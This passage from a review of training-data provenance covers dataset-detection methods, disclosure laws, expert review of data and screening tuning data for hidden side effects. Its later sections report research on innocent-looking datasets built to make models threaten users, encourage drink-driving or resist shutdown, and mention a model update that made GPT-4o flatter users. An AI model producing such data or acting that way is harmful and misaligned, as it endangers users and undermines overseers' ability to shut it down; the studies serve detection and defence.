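where $f_D(w)$ is the word's frequency in the dataset and $f_L(w)$ its frequency in ordinary language. Words that are unusually common in the dataset score highly. From these scores the program calculates $\gamma$, the difference in vocabulary between the two sets of text, and $m$, their similarity in meaning, with more weight on passages that contain distinctive words. The overall similarity is

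$$\Delta = \frac{m}{e^{k\gamma}},$$

with $k$ a fixed constant. Two texts must therefore be close in both meaning and vocabulary to score near 1.

The researchers first tested the measure by comparing datasets directly. They split a collection of real online medical consultations in two, and the halves had a similarity of 0.990. Rewording one half with a language model lowered this only to 0.966, while consultations generated by ChatGPT scored 0.587. When testing a model, the program reports a match only if the similarity is above 0.5 with 95 per cent confidence.

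Huang and colleagues tuned three small open models on medical and legal text. In some runs they tried to hide the source by rewording the data, or by passing what one model had learned to another through different text. The method for detecting whether a model had used a dataset was right in 95.62 per cent of cases where the model had used it, and wrongly reported a match in 4.38 per cent of cases where the model had not. It also worked on a version of GPT-4.1 nano they had tuned through OpenAI's service.

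These rates are probably optimistic for new data. The researchers chose the 0.5 threshold after seeing how these same datasets scored, and they averaged the rates over the range of thresholds that worked well. They also had only three pairs of private and unrelated datasets.

The false alarms matter more when an owner checks many models without a particular reason for suspicion. If one model in 100 had really used the data, the share of reported matches that were correct would be

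$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.9562}{0.01 \times 0.9562 + 0.99 \times 0.0438} \approx 0.18.$$

If the owner already had good reason to think that half of the models had used the data, the share would be about 96 per cent. A match is therefore useful supporting evidence, but weak by itself.

The method fails when the private data closely resemble other data the developer might have used, because it then has nothing distinctive to detect. It also becomes unreliable when a small amount of private data is mixed into a much larger pool. This seriously limits its use in finding hidden bias, since a few hundred examples among nearly a million were enough to change how Tülu 3 described its maker. The tester must also already have a copy of the suspect dataset, so the method can only confirm a guess about where data came from.

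Methods that identify the dataset a model was trained on can also threaten privacy by exposing the dataset's contents. Huang and colleagues recovered more than 20 per cent of the personal information they looked for, such as names, from the tuned models. They also tuned models on different mixtures of court rulings from Delaware and Arizona, and correctly identified the proportions in all three models they tested by comparing the outputs with five candidate mixtures. Training with differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any single record can affect a model, did not hide which dataset a model had used. This helps an owner who wants to prove misuse, but it also means a hospital cannot rely on the technique to keep the make-up of its patient records secret.

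### Disclosure laws in California and the European Union

California and the European Union now require developers to describe their training data publicly. California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires a "high-level summary" of the data used to train generative AI systems. According to Morrison Foerster's *Exploring California’s Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* (2026), the law also applies to companies that tune or substantially modify a model, and the summary must cover 12 categories, including the sources of the data, any personal or copyrighted material, cleaning and filtering, and synthetic data. The law does not expressly require a searchable list of individual works (Popular AI, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026).

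The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. In *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, Maynard says the duty began on 2 August 2025 and calls the official template "deliberately modest". The template covers every stage from pre-training to post-training. Open Future, a group that campaigns for openness, had proposed a stricter version. In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, it complains that the official template accepts broad ranges for the amount of data and asks for very little about licensed data.

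Compliance has been weak. By March 2026 only four providers had published the EU summary, all for small or open-source models, according to ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026). Larger companies have tended to publish general statements. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* reproduces passages from Mistral and Google that list public data, licensed data, user data and little else.

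OpenAI's California disclosure likewise lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers. A statement this general would have been equally true of GPT-4o before and after the update that made it flatter people, because the term "user data" does not show whether thumbs-up ratings are being used in a new way.

xAI, the developer of Grok, has challenged the Californian law in court, arguing that it forces the company to reveal trade secrets and violates its right to free speech. A federal judge refused to block the law temporarily. xAI asked an appeals court on 18 November 2026 to reverse that decision, and the court had not published a ruling by 28 November. LawAI, which studies the law of AI, expects the case to influence how courts treat other laws on AI transparency.

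### Orr's objection and the case for disclosure

*What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) argues that even a much more detailed list of a dataset's contents would not make companies accountable. People build datasets through improvised decisions, then write documents that present these as a tidy plan. A reader learns what was included but not why, so cannot contest the choice. Orr gives the example of web crawlers, the programs that collect pages for training. Companies do not reveal how their crawlers select pages, although research on crawling has found that this selection can favour older, well-linked English pages from established institutions.

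Supporters of disclosure point out that outsiders have very little information about training data. Hugging Face's *Training Data Transparency in AI* notes that journalists and scholars have to study open datasets as substitutes for the closed ones used for commercial products. Tech Policy Press's *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, whose authors filed a brief in the xAI case, compares the disclosure laws to consumer protection rules that let people know what is in their breakfast cereal.

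The research on tuning supports part of each argument. Access to a dataset's complete contents can be very useful, as the search of Tülu 3's examples showed, and a one-page summary would not have allowed that search. But the contents alone would not have revealed the selection rule that led one student model to answer in Spanish.

However, a record of what developers did is probably more useful for finding a hidden bias than their reasons for doing it. A reviewer might well have accepted Cursor's reason for discarding invalid tool calls, but the useful fact was that Cursor had discarded them. California's law already requires developers to report on cleaning and filtering, so regulators could obtain some of this information by demanding more precise answers. Reasons matter more for Orr's concern, whether people affected by a dataset can challenge the decisions behind it.

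## Review of data by people who know the field

A provenance record helps only if its reader can tell which entries matter. Suppose a record notes that a hospital's wards and its emergency department use different scanners. A radiologist who works there knows that the two departments also see different patients, so a model that recognises the scanner has learned something about who is likely to be ill. A programmer may dismiss the same note as a technicality.

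That radiologist is a domain expert, someone with deep knowledge of the field where the system will be used. A 2024 paper by Clemens-Sewall and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory lists twelve questions for data scientists to ask such experts while preparing training data. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University supported the work. According to the university's *SEI and DOD Center to Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems*, the institute and the US Department of Defense launched a centre in 2023 for measuring trust in AI systems, a subject without established standards.

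The questions rest on a definition of trustworthiness that requires a system to be optimised for the inputs it will meet in use. In the notation of the earlier section, its developers must aim for a high $a_Q(f)$, the accuracy in operating conditions, even if that lowers $a_P(f)$, the accuracy on the data they have. Clemens-Sewall and colleagues consider this necessary for trust but not sufficient. They define performance as whatever users expect of the system, which may include treating different groups alike.

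To apply the definition, a developer has to know what the inputs will be like in real use. If no sample of those inputs is available, an expert or an official source may be able to estimate their main features, such as the share of ships that are military.

### The twelve questions

| | Subject | What the data scientist asks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Task | What should the system do? |
| 2 | Current approach | How do people do this work now? |
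| 3 | Current limitations | Which shortcomings should the system fix? |
| 4 | Evaluation | How will users judge the results? |
| 5 | Systematic noise | What equipment recorded the data, and does it distort them in a regular way? Does any feature or label merely stand in for the thing of interest? |
| 6 | Missing values | What does a gap mean, and are some records more likely to have one? |
| 7 | Allowable values | Which values, or combinations of values, are impossible? |
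| 8 | Useful features | Could a trained person do the task from these data alone, and if not, what is missing? |
| 9 | Selected characteristics | Across which kinds of case must the system be equally reliable? |
| 10 | Coverage | Do the data contain something similar to every input in real use? |
| 11 | Covariate shift | Which inputs are more or less common in use than in the data? |
| 12 | Label shift | Would the right answer in use ever differ from the label in the data? |

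The first four establish what the job is. Without them, a data scientist who builds a document classifier may report an accuracy and stop there. An expert could add that some categories matter far more than others, that people do worse on the same documents, or that experts often disagree about them. Questions 5 to 9 concern the features and labels, and the answers guide changes to the data. The last three compare the data with real use. (Question 12 is about what most authors call concept shift.)

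### From an answer to a change in the data

Question 6 shows how the procedure works. Suppose a table of 2,000 ships, half of them military, has a column for age, but 300 of the ages are missing. The data scientist prepares for the meeting by counting and plotting the gaps, and finds that 280 of them belong to military ships. The expert explains that some navies keep such details secret. Deleting the incomplete records would remove 28 per cent of the military ships but only 2 per cent of the civilian ones.

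The two agree to fill the gaps instead. The data scientist tries several methods, such as using the average age or copying the age of the most similar ship, and shows the expert how each changes individual records. If using the average lists a new destroyer as 30 years old, the expert can reject that method before any model trains on the result. Clemens-Sewall and colleagues point out that experts can review simple methods more easily than neural networks.

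To prepare for question 7, the data scientist computes the range of each feature and flags possible outliers. For question 12, they can train a preliminary model, pick out the examples that are hardest for it to classify, and ask the expert whether those examples are labeled correctly.

Clemens-Sewall and colleagues want this to be a two-way conversation. A data scientist who only collects answers may not know what to ask next, and an expert who doesn't know what a model can pick up may leave out the decisive detail. They need enough shared vocabulary to do the work, though not mastery of each other's profession, and they have to update that vocabulary as the project changes.

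### Selected characteristics and three kinds of fairness

Research on fairness mostly concerns legally protected attributes such as race and sex. Clemens-Sewall and colleagues extend its methods to any "selected characteristic", a property that someone has decided should not affect how well the system performs. For a model that predicts whether chemicals are toxic, the selected characteristic might be whether a chemical is pharmaceutical or industrial.

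In their ship example, the model predicts a ship's country of origin, and the selected characteristic is the type of ship, $s$, which is military ($m$) or civilian ($c$). Let $y=1$ if the ship really comes from a given country and $\hat y=1$ if the model assigns it to that country. The paper considers three conditions:

- Equal opportunity: the model recognises that country's ships equally often among both types, $P(\hat y=1 \mid m, y=1) = P(\hat y=1 \mid c, y=1)$.
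- Equalised odds: the same holds, and the model also wrongly assigns other countries' ships to it equally often, $P(\hat y=1 \mid m, y=0) = P(\hat y=1 \mid c, y=0)$.
- Demographic parity: the model assigns the same share of each type to the country, whatever the truth, $P(\hat y=1 \mid m) = P(\hat y=1 \mid c)$.

An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Of 100 military ships, 60 come from the country, and of 100 civilian ships, 20 do. A model recognises 54 of the 60 and 18 of the 20, which is 90 per cent of each group, so it satisfies equal opportunity. It wrongly assigns 2 of the other 40 military ships and 4 of the other 80 civilian ships to the country, which is 5 per cent of each group, so it also satisfies equalised odds. But in total it assigns 56 military ships and only 22 civilian ships to the country, which violates demographic parity.

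A perfect model would also violate this condition, because it would assign 60 ships of one type and 20 of the other to the country. A model that satisfies the condition must assign the same number $k$ of each type to the country, so it makes at least $|60-k| + |k-20| \geq 40$ mistakes among the 200 ships. Clemens-Sewall and colleagues argue that improving fairness also supports performance, because the expert has ruled out the relationship between ship type and country. Their argument holds only if the users want equal shares more than correct answers, which they probably don't when the task is to identify ships. The data scientist should therefore ask which condition the expert has in mind.

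Selected characteristics can also help developers find shortcuts. In the invented pool of photographs from two cameras, suppose the camera is the selected characteristic and the type of ship is the label. The rule "camera A means military" labels every civilian ship from camera A as military, but no civilian ship from camera B, so it fails equalised odds as badly as a model can. The developer could not check equal opportunity, because the pool has no military ships from camera B, and would therefore know to collect photographs of them.

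### Applying the questions to the ship photographs

A data scientist who asks question 5 about those photographs will learn that two cameras took them. That may not be enough, because the question is about distortion and an expert might truthfully reply that both cameras take excellent pictures. The data scientist also needs to ask who used each camera and where, then count the ship types for each camera. The next steps are to record the camera for every photograph and to get pictures of military ships from camera B and more pictures of civilian ships from camera A, for both training and testing. Question 5 usually leads to standard techniques for removing noise, but these may not be enough here because traces of a camera can survive ordinary processing.

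Question 10 applies to the case mentioned earlier, in which all the photographs come from tropical seas and the system will work in the Arctic. The expert points out that there is no sea ice in the data and estimates the share $r$ of Arctic inputs that will contain it. If the model's accuracy on ice-free Arctic inputs is $a$, its overall accuracy $A$ could be anywhere in the range

$$(1-r)\,a \;\leq\; A \;\leq\; (1-r)\,a + r.$$

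With $r = 0.3$ and $a = 0.9$, that is between 63 and 93 per cent. Rearranging the existing photographs can't narrow the range. The developer must either collect pictures with ice or restrict the system to open water. Until then, the developer should report the score as applying only to ice-free seas.

Question 11 and its follow-up about the mix of labels cover cases that appear in the data in the wrong proportions. Clemens-Sewall and colleagues recommend SHELF, a method and software with which experts each give an estimate and say how uncertain it is. Suppose the experts agree that 70 per cent of the ships the system sees in use will be military, but only half of the 2,000 photographs show military ships. The data scientist can then use rejection sampling, which keeps each example with a probability proportional to $q/p$, its frequency in use divided by its frequency in the data. The ratio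 is $0.7/0.5 = 1.4$ for military ships and $0.3/0.5 = 0.6$ for civilian ones. Dividing both by 1.4 gives probabilities of 1 and about 0.43, so the data scientist keeps all 1,000 military photographs and about 429 of the civilian ones. A test set drawn from these has the right mix of ships, but its mix of cameras is still wrong.

The estimate does not have to be exact. For the classifier in the first section, which correctly classifies 80 per cent of military ships and 95 per cent of civilian ones, an error of ten points in the military share changes the predicted overall accuracy by only 1.5 points. The same error would matter more if the two accuracies were further apart.

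Question 12 might reveal that the people who labelled the photographs counted armed coastguard cutters as civilian, while the navy that will use the system wants them classed as military. Clemens-Sewall and colleagues suggest lowering the model's threshold for classifying a vessel as military. This works if the labellers were generally too reluctant to label doubtful cases military. If the difference is confined to cutters, a lower threshold will also misclassify some trawlers as military, so relabelling the cutters is better. The test labels have to change as well, or the corrected model's classifications will be scored as errors when they match what the navy wants.

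### What experts find, and how often they disagree

Expert review can expose serious faults in widely used data. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) had two radiologists check the labels of a subset of images from two large public X-ray collections. The radiologists disagreed substantially with the labels, which a program had produced from doctors' written reports. Such programs often misread negation. In one case, the doctor found nothing "to suggest pneumonia", but the program recorded pneumonia.

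Another audit, *CleanPatrick* (Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2025), covered a public collection of 16,577 photographs of skin diseases. The researchers collected almost 500,000 yes-or-no judgements from 933 crowd workers, recruited through a platform that screens people for medical knowledge. According to the combined judgements, 4 per cent of the images did not belong in the collection, and 32 per cent had a diagnosis that was clearly wrong. Of the images checked for near duplicates, 21 per cent had one. Duplicates matter for testing because a model can do well on a held-out photograph by memorising a nearly identical one in its training data.

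The team then asked three experienced dermatologists to check 400 samples for each kind of fault, because it could not afford a full review. The dermatologists' majority verdict matched the crowd's for 96 per cent of the duplicates and misplaced images but for only 67 per cent of the wrong diagnoses. The dermatologists also disagreed with one another about diagnoses, so their verdict is not a perfect standard either.

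Researchers usually measure agreement with a statistic that allows for luck. If raters agree on a share $p_o$ of cases and would agree on a share $p_e$ by chance, Cohen's kappa is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more than chance. Related statistics estimate chance differently. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), a study of hospital records, experts agreed on 75 per cent of one set of simple questions, yet kappa was only 0.34. The answer to 72.5 per cent of the questions was "false", and two people who answered "false" that often at random would agree about 60 per cent of the time.

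The table gives agreement for several kinds of judgement. The X-ray figures come from *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (2026). The battlefield figures come from *A doctrine-grounded visual question answering dataset for Tactical Combat Casualty Care* (2026), a set of pictures and questions for testing AI on the treatment of wounded soldiers. The studies use different statistics, so the figures are best compared within each study.

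| Judgement | Experts | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Are two skin photographs near duplicates? | 3 dermatologists | 0.91 |
| Does the photograph belong in the collection? | 3 dermatologists | 0.60 |
| Is the diagnosis clearly wrong? | 3 dermatologists | 0.42 |
| Does the X-ray show a hiatal hernia? | Radiologists | 0.81 |
| Does it show airspace opacity? | Radiologists | 0.48 |
| Is the label of a battlefield picture correct? | 2 physicians | 0.80 |
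| How severe is it? | 2 physicians | 0.27 |

Experts agree well about things they can define precisely. *CheXthought* (2026), which analysed 47,297 readings of 22,712 X-rays, attributes most of the disagreement between readers to unclear definitions of the findings rather than to their rarity. A developer may therefore gain more from defining a label precisely than from hiring another expert to apply a vague one. The hospitals studied by Zech and colleagues had this problem with the pneumonia label, which one of them also applied to possible pneumonia.

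Many disagreements between experts are harmless. In the myeloma study, experts agreed at once on 326 of 500 items. Of the disagreements, about three-quarters were between equivalent answers or made no clinical difference, and 8.4 per cent were clinically significant.

### What to do when experts disagree

A team needs to decide how to combine experts' opinions before asking for them. *Towards Reliable Dermatology Evaluation Benchmarks* (2023) removes an image only if every expert flags it. Suppose three experts make independent mistakes, and each notices 80 per cent of real faults and wrongly flags 10 per cent of sound images. Requiring all three to agree catches $0.8^3$, or 51 per cent, of the faults and discards 0.1 per cent of the sound images. Acting on any single flag catches 99 per cent of the faults but discards 27 per cent of the sound images.

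The cautious rule is suitable for deciding what to delete, because removing unusual but correct examples can itself introduce a bias. A single flag is enough reason to look at an image again or test similar ones separately. Real experts share training and habits, so their mistakes are not independent, and these figures overstate how much a third opinion adds.

Disagreement among experts also affects testing. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a set of 500 X-rays that five radiologists checked for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. All five saw it in 32 images and all five ruled it out in 200, so they disagreed on the other 268, more than half the set. A tester who scores a model against the majority vote treats many contested answers as facts.

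*Simultaneous hyperkinetic movement disorders phenotyping* (2026), a study of children's movement disorders, handles this by scoring its model under several definitions of the label, including one that leaves out disputed cases. Leaving them out can make the test easier, because disputed cases tend to be difficult. In the battlefield study, five AI models averaged 79 per cent on labels that both physicians accepted and 65 per cent on those that both questioned, though the margin of error puts the gap anywhere from 0 to 28 points. The models may have done worse because the pictures were hard or because the labels were wrong. Reporting scores with and without the disputed cases at least keeps a tester from mistaking an easier test for a better model.

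### Why teams cut expert review short

*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) reports a 12-week study of a university team building a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. One researcher joined the team, observed about 71 hours of its work, and interviewed the three developers and several of the teaching consultants who served as experts.

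The developers wanted recordings of real consultations, but recording might have changed the conversations and discouraged lecturers from taking part. They staged a few consultations with four volunteers instead, but the transcripts were too few and too messy. They then built a program to simulate a lecturer, and 18 paid experts typed replies to it, producing over 130 dialogues. One expert found the program's problems repetitive, could manage only two or three dialogues at a time, and picked the more interesting problems to stay alert. Experts did write the replies, but the program determined which problems came up, and at least one expert's boredom influenced which ones got answers. A provenance record that listed the dialogues as "written by experts" would not show either effect.

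The team judged 130 dialogues too few for tuning, so it generated 1,000 synthetic ones in the same style. It did not have time to evaluate these directly and checked only what the tuned model produced. The experts were also supposed to rate the chatbot's answers, but this was so tedious that the developers took over, with help from a language model whose scores changed when they changed the prompt. The team valued expert judgement, but at each step replaced it with something that took less time or money. Szymanski and colleagues observed only one team, so they can't say how common this is, but time and money limit most projects.

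Larger datasets are much harder for experts to read in full. At one minute per example, one person would need almost 16,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work, to read the 940,000 examples used to tune Tülu 3. Cursor can retrain its coding model every five hours, so nobody could read all the new data before each release. Experts on such projects can still review the rules for collecting, filtering and scoring data, which change much less often than the data.

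Software can take over part of the reading. *CuratorMAS* (2026) describes a team of AI agents that curates datasets to match a user's request. In tests on three datasets, it cut the share of bad examples by up to 36 percentage points. Models trained on the curated data improved by up to 8.9 points on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. Such agents are difficult to check, so *Scrub Data* surrounds them with controls that keep every operation on the data reproducible, which could at least let an expert inspect what they did.

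Programs also do poorly on the faults that people find hard to detect. In Gröger and colleagues' audit, the best program had an AUC of 0.92 for near duplicates but only 0.58 for wrong diagnoses, little better than guessing. *We Need Improved Data Curation and Attribution in AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025) argues for automation on the grounds that imperfect curation is better than none. That may be true of missing descriptions in scientific archives, the paper's main concern, but cleaning data can also create a bias, as Cursor found when it discarded invalid tool calls.

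### How far the twelve questions reach

Clemens-Sewall and colleagues offer a framework but report no trial of it. Their longer 2025 guide likewise draws together tools and methods from earlier research. The studies above show that experts find faults in data, but none compares a team that used the twelve questions with one that did not.

There is little evidence about such methods in general. *A Survey of Domain Knowledge Elicitation in Applied Machine Learning* (Kerrigan, Hullman and Bertini, 2021) found few attempts to measure how well any particular method worked. It examined 28 papers and found 73 separate instances of researchers drawing on experts' knowledge. In 75 per cent of those instances, the researchers did nothing to check what the experts told them, and in a third they did not say how they had obtained it. Only five papers mentioned that experts might be biased, although other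 research shows that experts tend to be overconfident.

A trial of the twelve questions would be feasible. Researchers could plant known biases in a dataset, such as the link between camera and ship type, and give it to several teams, each with access to the same kind of expert. Half the teams would use the questions and half would talk to the expert as they saw fit. The researchers would count the biases each team found and test the resulting models on independent data.

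Clemens-Sewall and colleagues' framework also begins only after data collection and labelling are over, so an expert may discover that the data contain no sea ice after the expedition has come home. If nobody recorded a selected characteristic, adding it counts as labelling and falls outside their procedure. A team could ask the same questions earlier. *Thomson* (2026), a report on language models developed with experts from Thomson Reuters, says that its core group of experts found problems in plans for collecting data and proposed new training tasks, which led to several datasets. The report does not measure how much this helped.

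A more basic limit is that experts can comment only on features that mean something to a person. Clemens-Sewall and colleagues acknowledge that an expert may know how often fishing boats appear in a strait but can't say how often a particular number in an image encoder's output should be high. *Test-Time Coverage* (2026), a study of self-driving cars, selects training data without experts, by matching it to unlabelled recordings from the conditions where the system will work. This requires access to those conditions, and unlabelled recordings can't show that the correct labels have changed, so question 12 would still need an expert.

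With hindsight, the questions are easy to match to the faults in earlier sections. An emergency doctor asked question 11 might well have said that new patients with a collapsed lung don't have a chest drain yet. Question 5 is about labels that only stand in for the thing of interest, and a thumbs-up is a poor stand-in for good advice. Almost anyone asked question 11 could have told Tülu 3's developers that most questions about who invented something name the right person. However, people might not have given these answers in advance.

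No such match exists for the side effects of tuning. All twelve questions concern the system's task, and none asks what else a model might learn from the data. An ornithologist could confirm that every old bird name was authentic without helping anyone to foresee answers from the nineteenth century. For lists of numbers from an owl-loving teacher, there may be no field whose experts could see anything wrong. Question 5 would still be useful if a developer treated the teacher model as the equipment that recorded the data, but the person who could answer it would be whoever ran the teacher. (The next section covers attempts to predict such effects, including forecasts by machine-learning researchers.)

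### Using the answers to plan tests

A defender of the proposal can reply that a review is useful even when it does not improve the data, because testers learn from it which conditions to cover. For the ship classifier, these are both kinds of ship from both cameras, seas with ice, and coastguard cutters with the navy's labels. Without the review, a tester would probably draw a random sample from the pool, which contains no military ships from camera B and no ice.

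DataEval, a software toolkit, helps testers work through such a list by checking whether test images represent the intended sensors, camera angles, weather and lighting, and by picking out subsets such as rainy scenes. Its measures of balance work only on conditions recorded for each image, so someone must think of a condition before the software can check it.

The list should be part of the provenance record. *AI Model Passport* (2025), a scheme for medical AI, would record who curated the data, their field and years of experience, and whether anyone validated the work. If the record also included the experts' answers, a team that later retrains the model could see which questions it needs to ask again. If the team added photographs from a third camera, for example, it would need to ask question 5 again but probably not question 7.

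If the same experts guide the data and the test, however, a condition they overlook will be missing from both, and the model will pass. A random sample of photographs from real patrols would include that condition in proportion to how often it occurs.

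## Trials of predicting behaviour from the data

Developers would save much time and avoid much risk if somebody could tell from a dataset, before training, that it would make a model dishonest or easier to misuse. The twelve questions for domain experts are not designed to predict such side effects. In 2026 researchers began to measure how well people and AI models can predict them.

### Thousands of ordinary-looking datasets

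Researchers previously knew of only a few dozen datasets with surprising side effects, such as the insecure code and the old bird names, which was too few to measure how well anyone predicts such effects. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, built 6,575. Each dataset has about 150 questions and answers and made a small model more likely to show one of eight behaviours. Four concern safety: recommending self-harm, treating drink-driving as normal, threatening the user and resisting being shut down. The other four are answering like a person from the nineteenth century, losing composure under criticism, favouring academic careers, and siding with a superior alien civilisation against humanity.

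An automated search produced the datasets by proposing or selecting candidates and favouring those that caused the target behaviour without looking suspicious. Such a search can favour candidates that merely fool the models judging them, so the researchers rescored the candidates with different, stronger judges. Of 9,119 candidates, 72 per cent passed.

To measure the side effect, Ye and colleagues tuned a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on each dataset. They then asked it $n$ test questions, between 75 and 96 depending on the behaviour. A judging model gave each answer $y_i$ to question $x_i$ a score $J$ of 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 1 for how clearly it showed the behaviour, and the dataset's score was the average,

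$$E = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(x_i, y_i).$$

A dataset passed if $E$ was above the 95 per cent interval for the untuned model and at least three answers showed some sign of the behaviour. This is a low threshold. One dataset for threatening the user passed with exactly three such answers out of 96.

To measure naturalness, the researchers had another model compare the datasets in pairs and choose the one that seemed more like real tuning data. They turned these choices into ratings, much as chess federations rate players from game results. Many of the datasets scored as high as a sample of Tülu 3's real tuning data, while the insecure-code dataset usually scored far lower.

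Three language models read each dataset and predicted which of the eight listed behaviours it would cause. The surprise score is the share of the three that chose wrongly. All three were wrong for 20 per cent of the datasets. In a harder version without the list, a model could make up to four guesses, and none was correct for 19 per cent of the datasets.

One dataset that all three models got wrong consists of friendly answers to everyday questions, such as how to make a rotisserie chicken last for two dinners. After being tuned on it, Qwen told a user who had drunk two glasses of wine, "You can definitely drive home". With hindsight, the breezy reassurance in some of the cooking answers looks like a clue, but many assistants answer that way.

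Ye and colleagues also used every dataset to tune five other models, which came from the Llama and Qwen families and had up to 14 billion parameters. The target behaviour increased in all five models for 72 per cent of the datasets. The share was 84 per cent for datasets whose effect the auditing models had predicted, but 53 per cent for those whose effect all three had failed to predict. The effects that are hardest to predict therefore seem to depend more on the particular model.

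The researchers later found that tuning on ordinary data is enough to push some of the behaviours above the threshold for a side effect. Some of the effects in the collection, and some of the transfers, may therefore come from tuning in general rather than from the particular examples. An enlarged release, with 18 behaviours, also requires each dataset to score well above a set of 40 models tuned on random samples of Tülu 3's data.

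### What machine-learning researchers could foresee

Ye and colleagues recruited 25 machine-learning researchers to predict which of eight behaviours a dataset would produce, using 64 datasets, eight for each behaviour. Each participant read nine datasets. One was an attention check whose examples openly showed the behaviour, and the team excluded the four people who got it wrong. The remaining 21 made 168 predictions about the real datasets.

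| | Correct if the dataset caused the behaviour at all (%) | Correct only for the target behaviour (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 21 researchers | 63 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86 | 57 |
| Chance | 50 | 12.5 |

Each of the 64 datasets caused at least one behaviour besides its target. The team discovered this after the trial and decided to count any behaviour a dataset caused as a correct answer, which is why chance is 50 per cent in the first column. By either measure, the people did only slightly better than guessing.

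GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, read each of the 64 datasets three times and named the target in 110 of its 192 answers. Another 44 answers counted as correct because GPT-5.6 Sol predicted that the tuned model would resist being shut down, which 43 of the datasets caused. A participant who always gave that answer without reading the data would have been right for 67 per cent of the datasets, which is above the researchers' average. Counting only the answers that named the target is therefore a better measure of what a reader learned from the data, and GPT-5.6 Sol also did far better than the people on that measure.

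Datasets with higher automatic surprise scores were also harder for people to predict. Participants scored 24 points above chance on datasets that all three auditing models had predicted, and 5 points above chance on those that none had. Participants were more accurate when they felt more confident.

However, the participants spent a median of 2.6 minutes on each dataset, and in about two-thirds of cases they looked only at the ten examples shown at first. A careful auditor with a day to work might do better. The participants were also experts in machine learning, not in the subjects of the data, so we can't tell from the trial what a cook or a careers adviser would have noticed.

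The 63 per cent figure also does not estimate how well people would foresee the effects of ordinary tuning data, because the search had favoured datasets that were hard to read. The datasets are synthetic and tiny compared with the 940,000 examples used for Tülu 3, and many of the effects are modest. When the team tuned the same small model again on 540 datasets from the enlarged release, only 66 per cent met that release's threshold a second time. Part of this drop is expected, since a dataset that only just passed the first time may have done so by chance.

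### Screening data by a model's internal activity

Several methods measure how the model that a developer plans to tune processes the training examples, which reading the text does not reveal. The log-linear score for stereotypes, described in an earlier section, does this too.

Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed one such method in 2025, using what they call persona vectors. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait such as "evil" or sycophancy, much like the steering vectors for cats and owls. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, describe how it can screen data. For a training question $x$ with answer $y$, let $y'$ be the answer that the untuned model would give by itself, and let $a$ be the activations. The score is

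$$v^\top\big[a(x,y) - a(x,y')\big],$$

where $v$ is the persona vector. Subtracting the model's own answer matters. If a training answer measures 3.0 along the "evil" direction (an invented figure) and the model's own answer measures 2.8, then training on it will change little. If the model's own answer measures 0.5, the example pushes hard towards the trait.

Kowal and colleagues tested the score on datasets in which half the examples were bad. They removed the highest-scoring examples, tuned a model on the rest and measured how "evil" it was. The score worked well for bad medical advice and extreme opinions, where the data resemble the trait. It was much less reliable for wrong answers to mathematics problems, where a version that saves computation by leaving out $y'$ sometimes failed completely. The method is weakest when the side effect has little to do with the subject of the data, which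 is also when a human reader most needs help.

The version that needs less computation did surprisingly well on real data. Kowal and colleagues tuned a model on a public collection of conversations written by people. This raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Tuning on only the 5 per cent of examples that the method rated safest gave the same instruction score and an "evil" score of 0.8. The harm was small to begin with, so this is better evidence that most of the data were unnecessary than that the method prevents serious faults.

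A developer can probably apply persona vectors early in training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that they appear within the first 0.22 per cent of Olmo 3's initial training, and that these early vectors still largely work for steering the finished assistant.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, don't need a vector for the trait. They average the untuned model's activations over the training examples to get $\bar h$, then add it to the activations while the model answers test questions:

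$$\tilde a = a + \alpha \bar h.$$

If the altered model starts naming pandas as its favourite animal, the method predicts that tuning would have the same effect. The researchers tried this on four datasets that produce a hidden preference, in which neither a keyword search nor a reading by GPT-4o had found anything. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each favourite.

| Favourite | Before tuning (%) | Forecast (%) | After tuning (%) |
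|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| United Kingdom | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

The first two forecasts are good. The third has the right direction but misses almost all of the change, and the fourth has the wrong direction. The method raised no false alarms on neutral data, but Wang and colleagues set the alarm threshold separately for each model and task. They also tried several values of $\alpha$ and reported the best result, which a developer can't do without already knowing the answer.

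### Finding faults that nobody has named

Persona vectors require a developer to name the trait in advance, and Wang and colleagues' method requires suitable test questions. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) look for whatever distinguishes better answers from worse ones in preference data. They use a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable idea such as religion or refusal.

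The program first records which features occur in each answer. The researchers group features that tend to occur together, and sort the pairs of answers by topic. For pair $i$ and feature group $m$, let $u_{i,m}$ be how much more often the features occur in the better answer than in the worse one. For each topic $k$, with $B_k$ the set of pairs on that topic, they calculate

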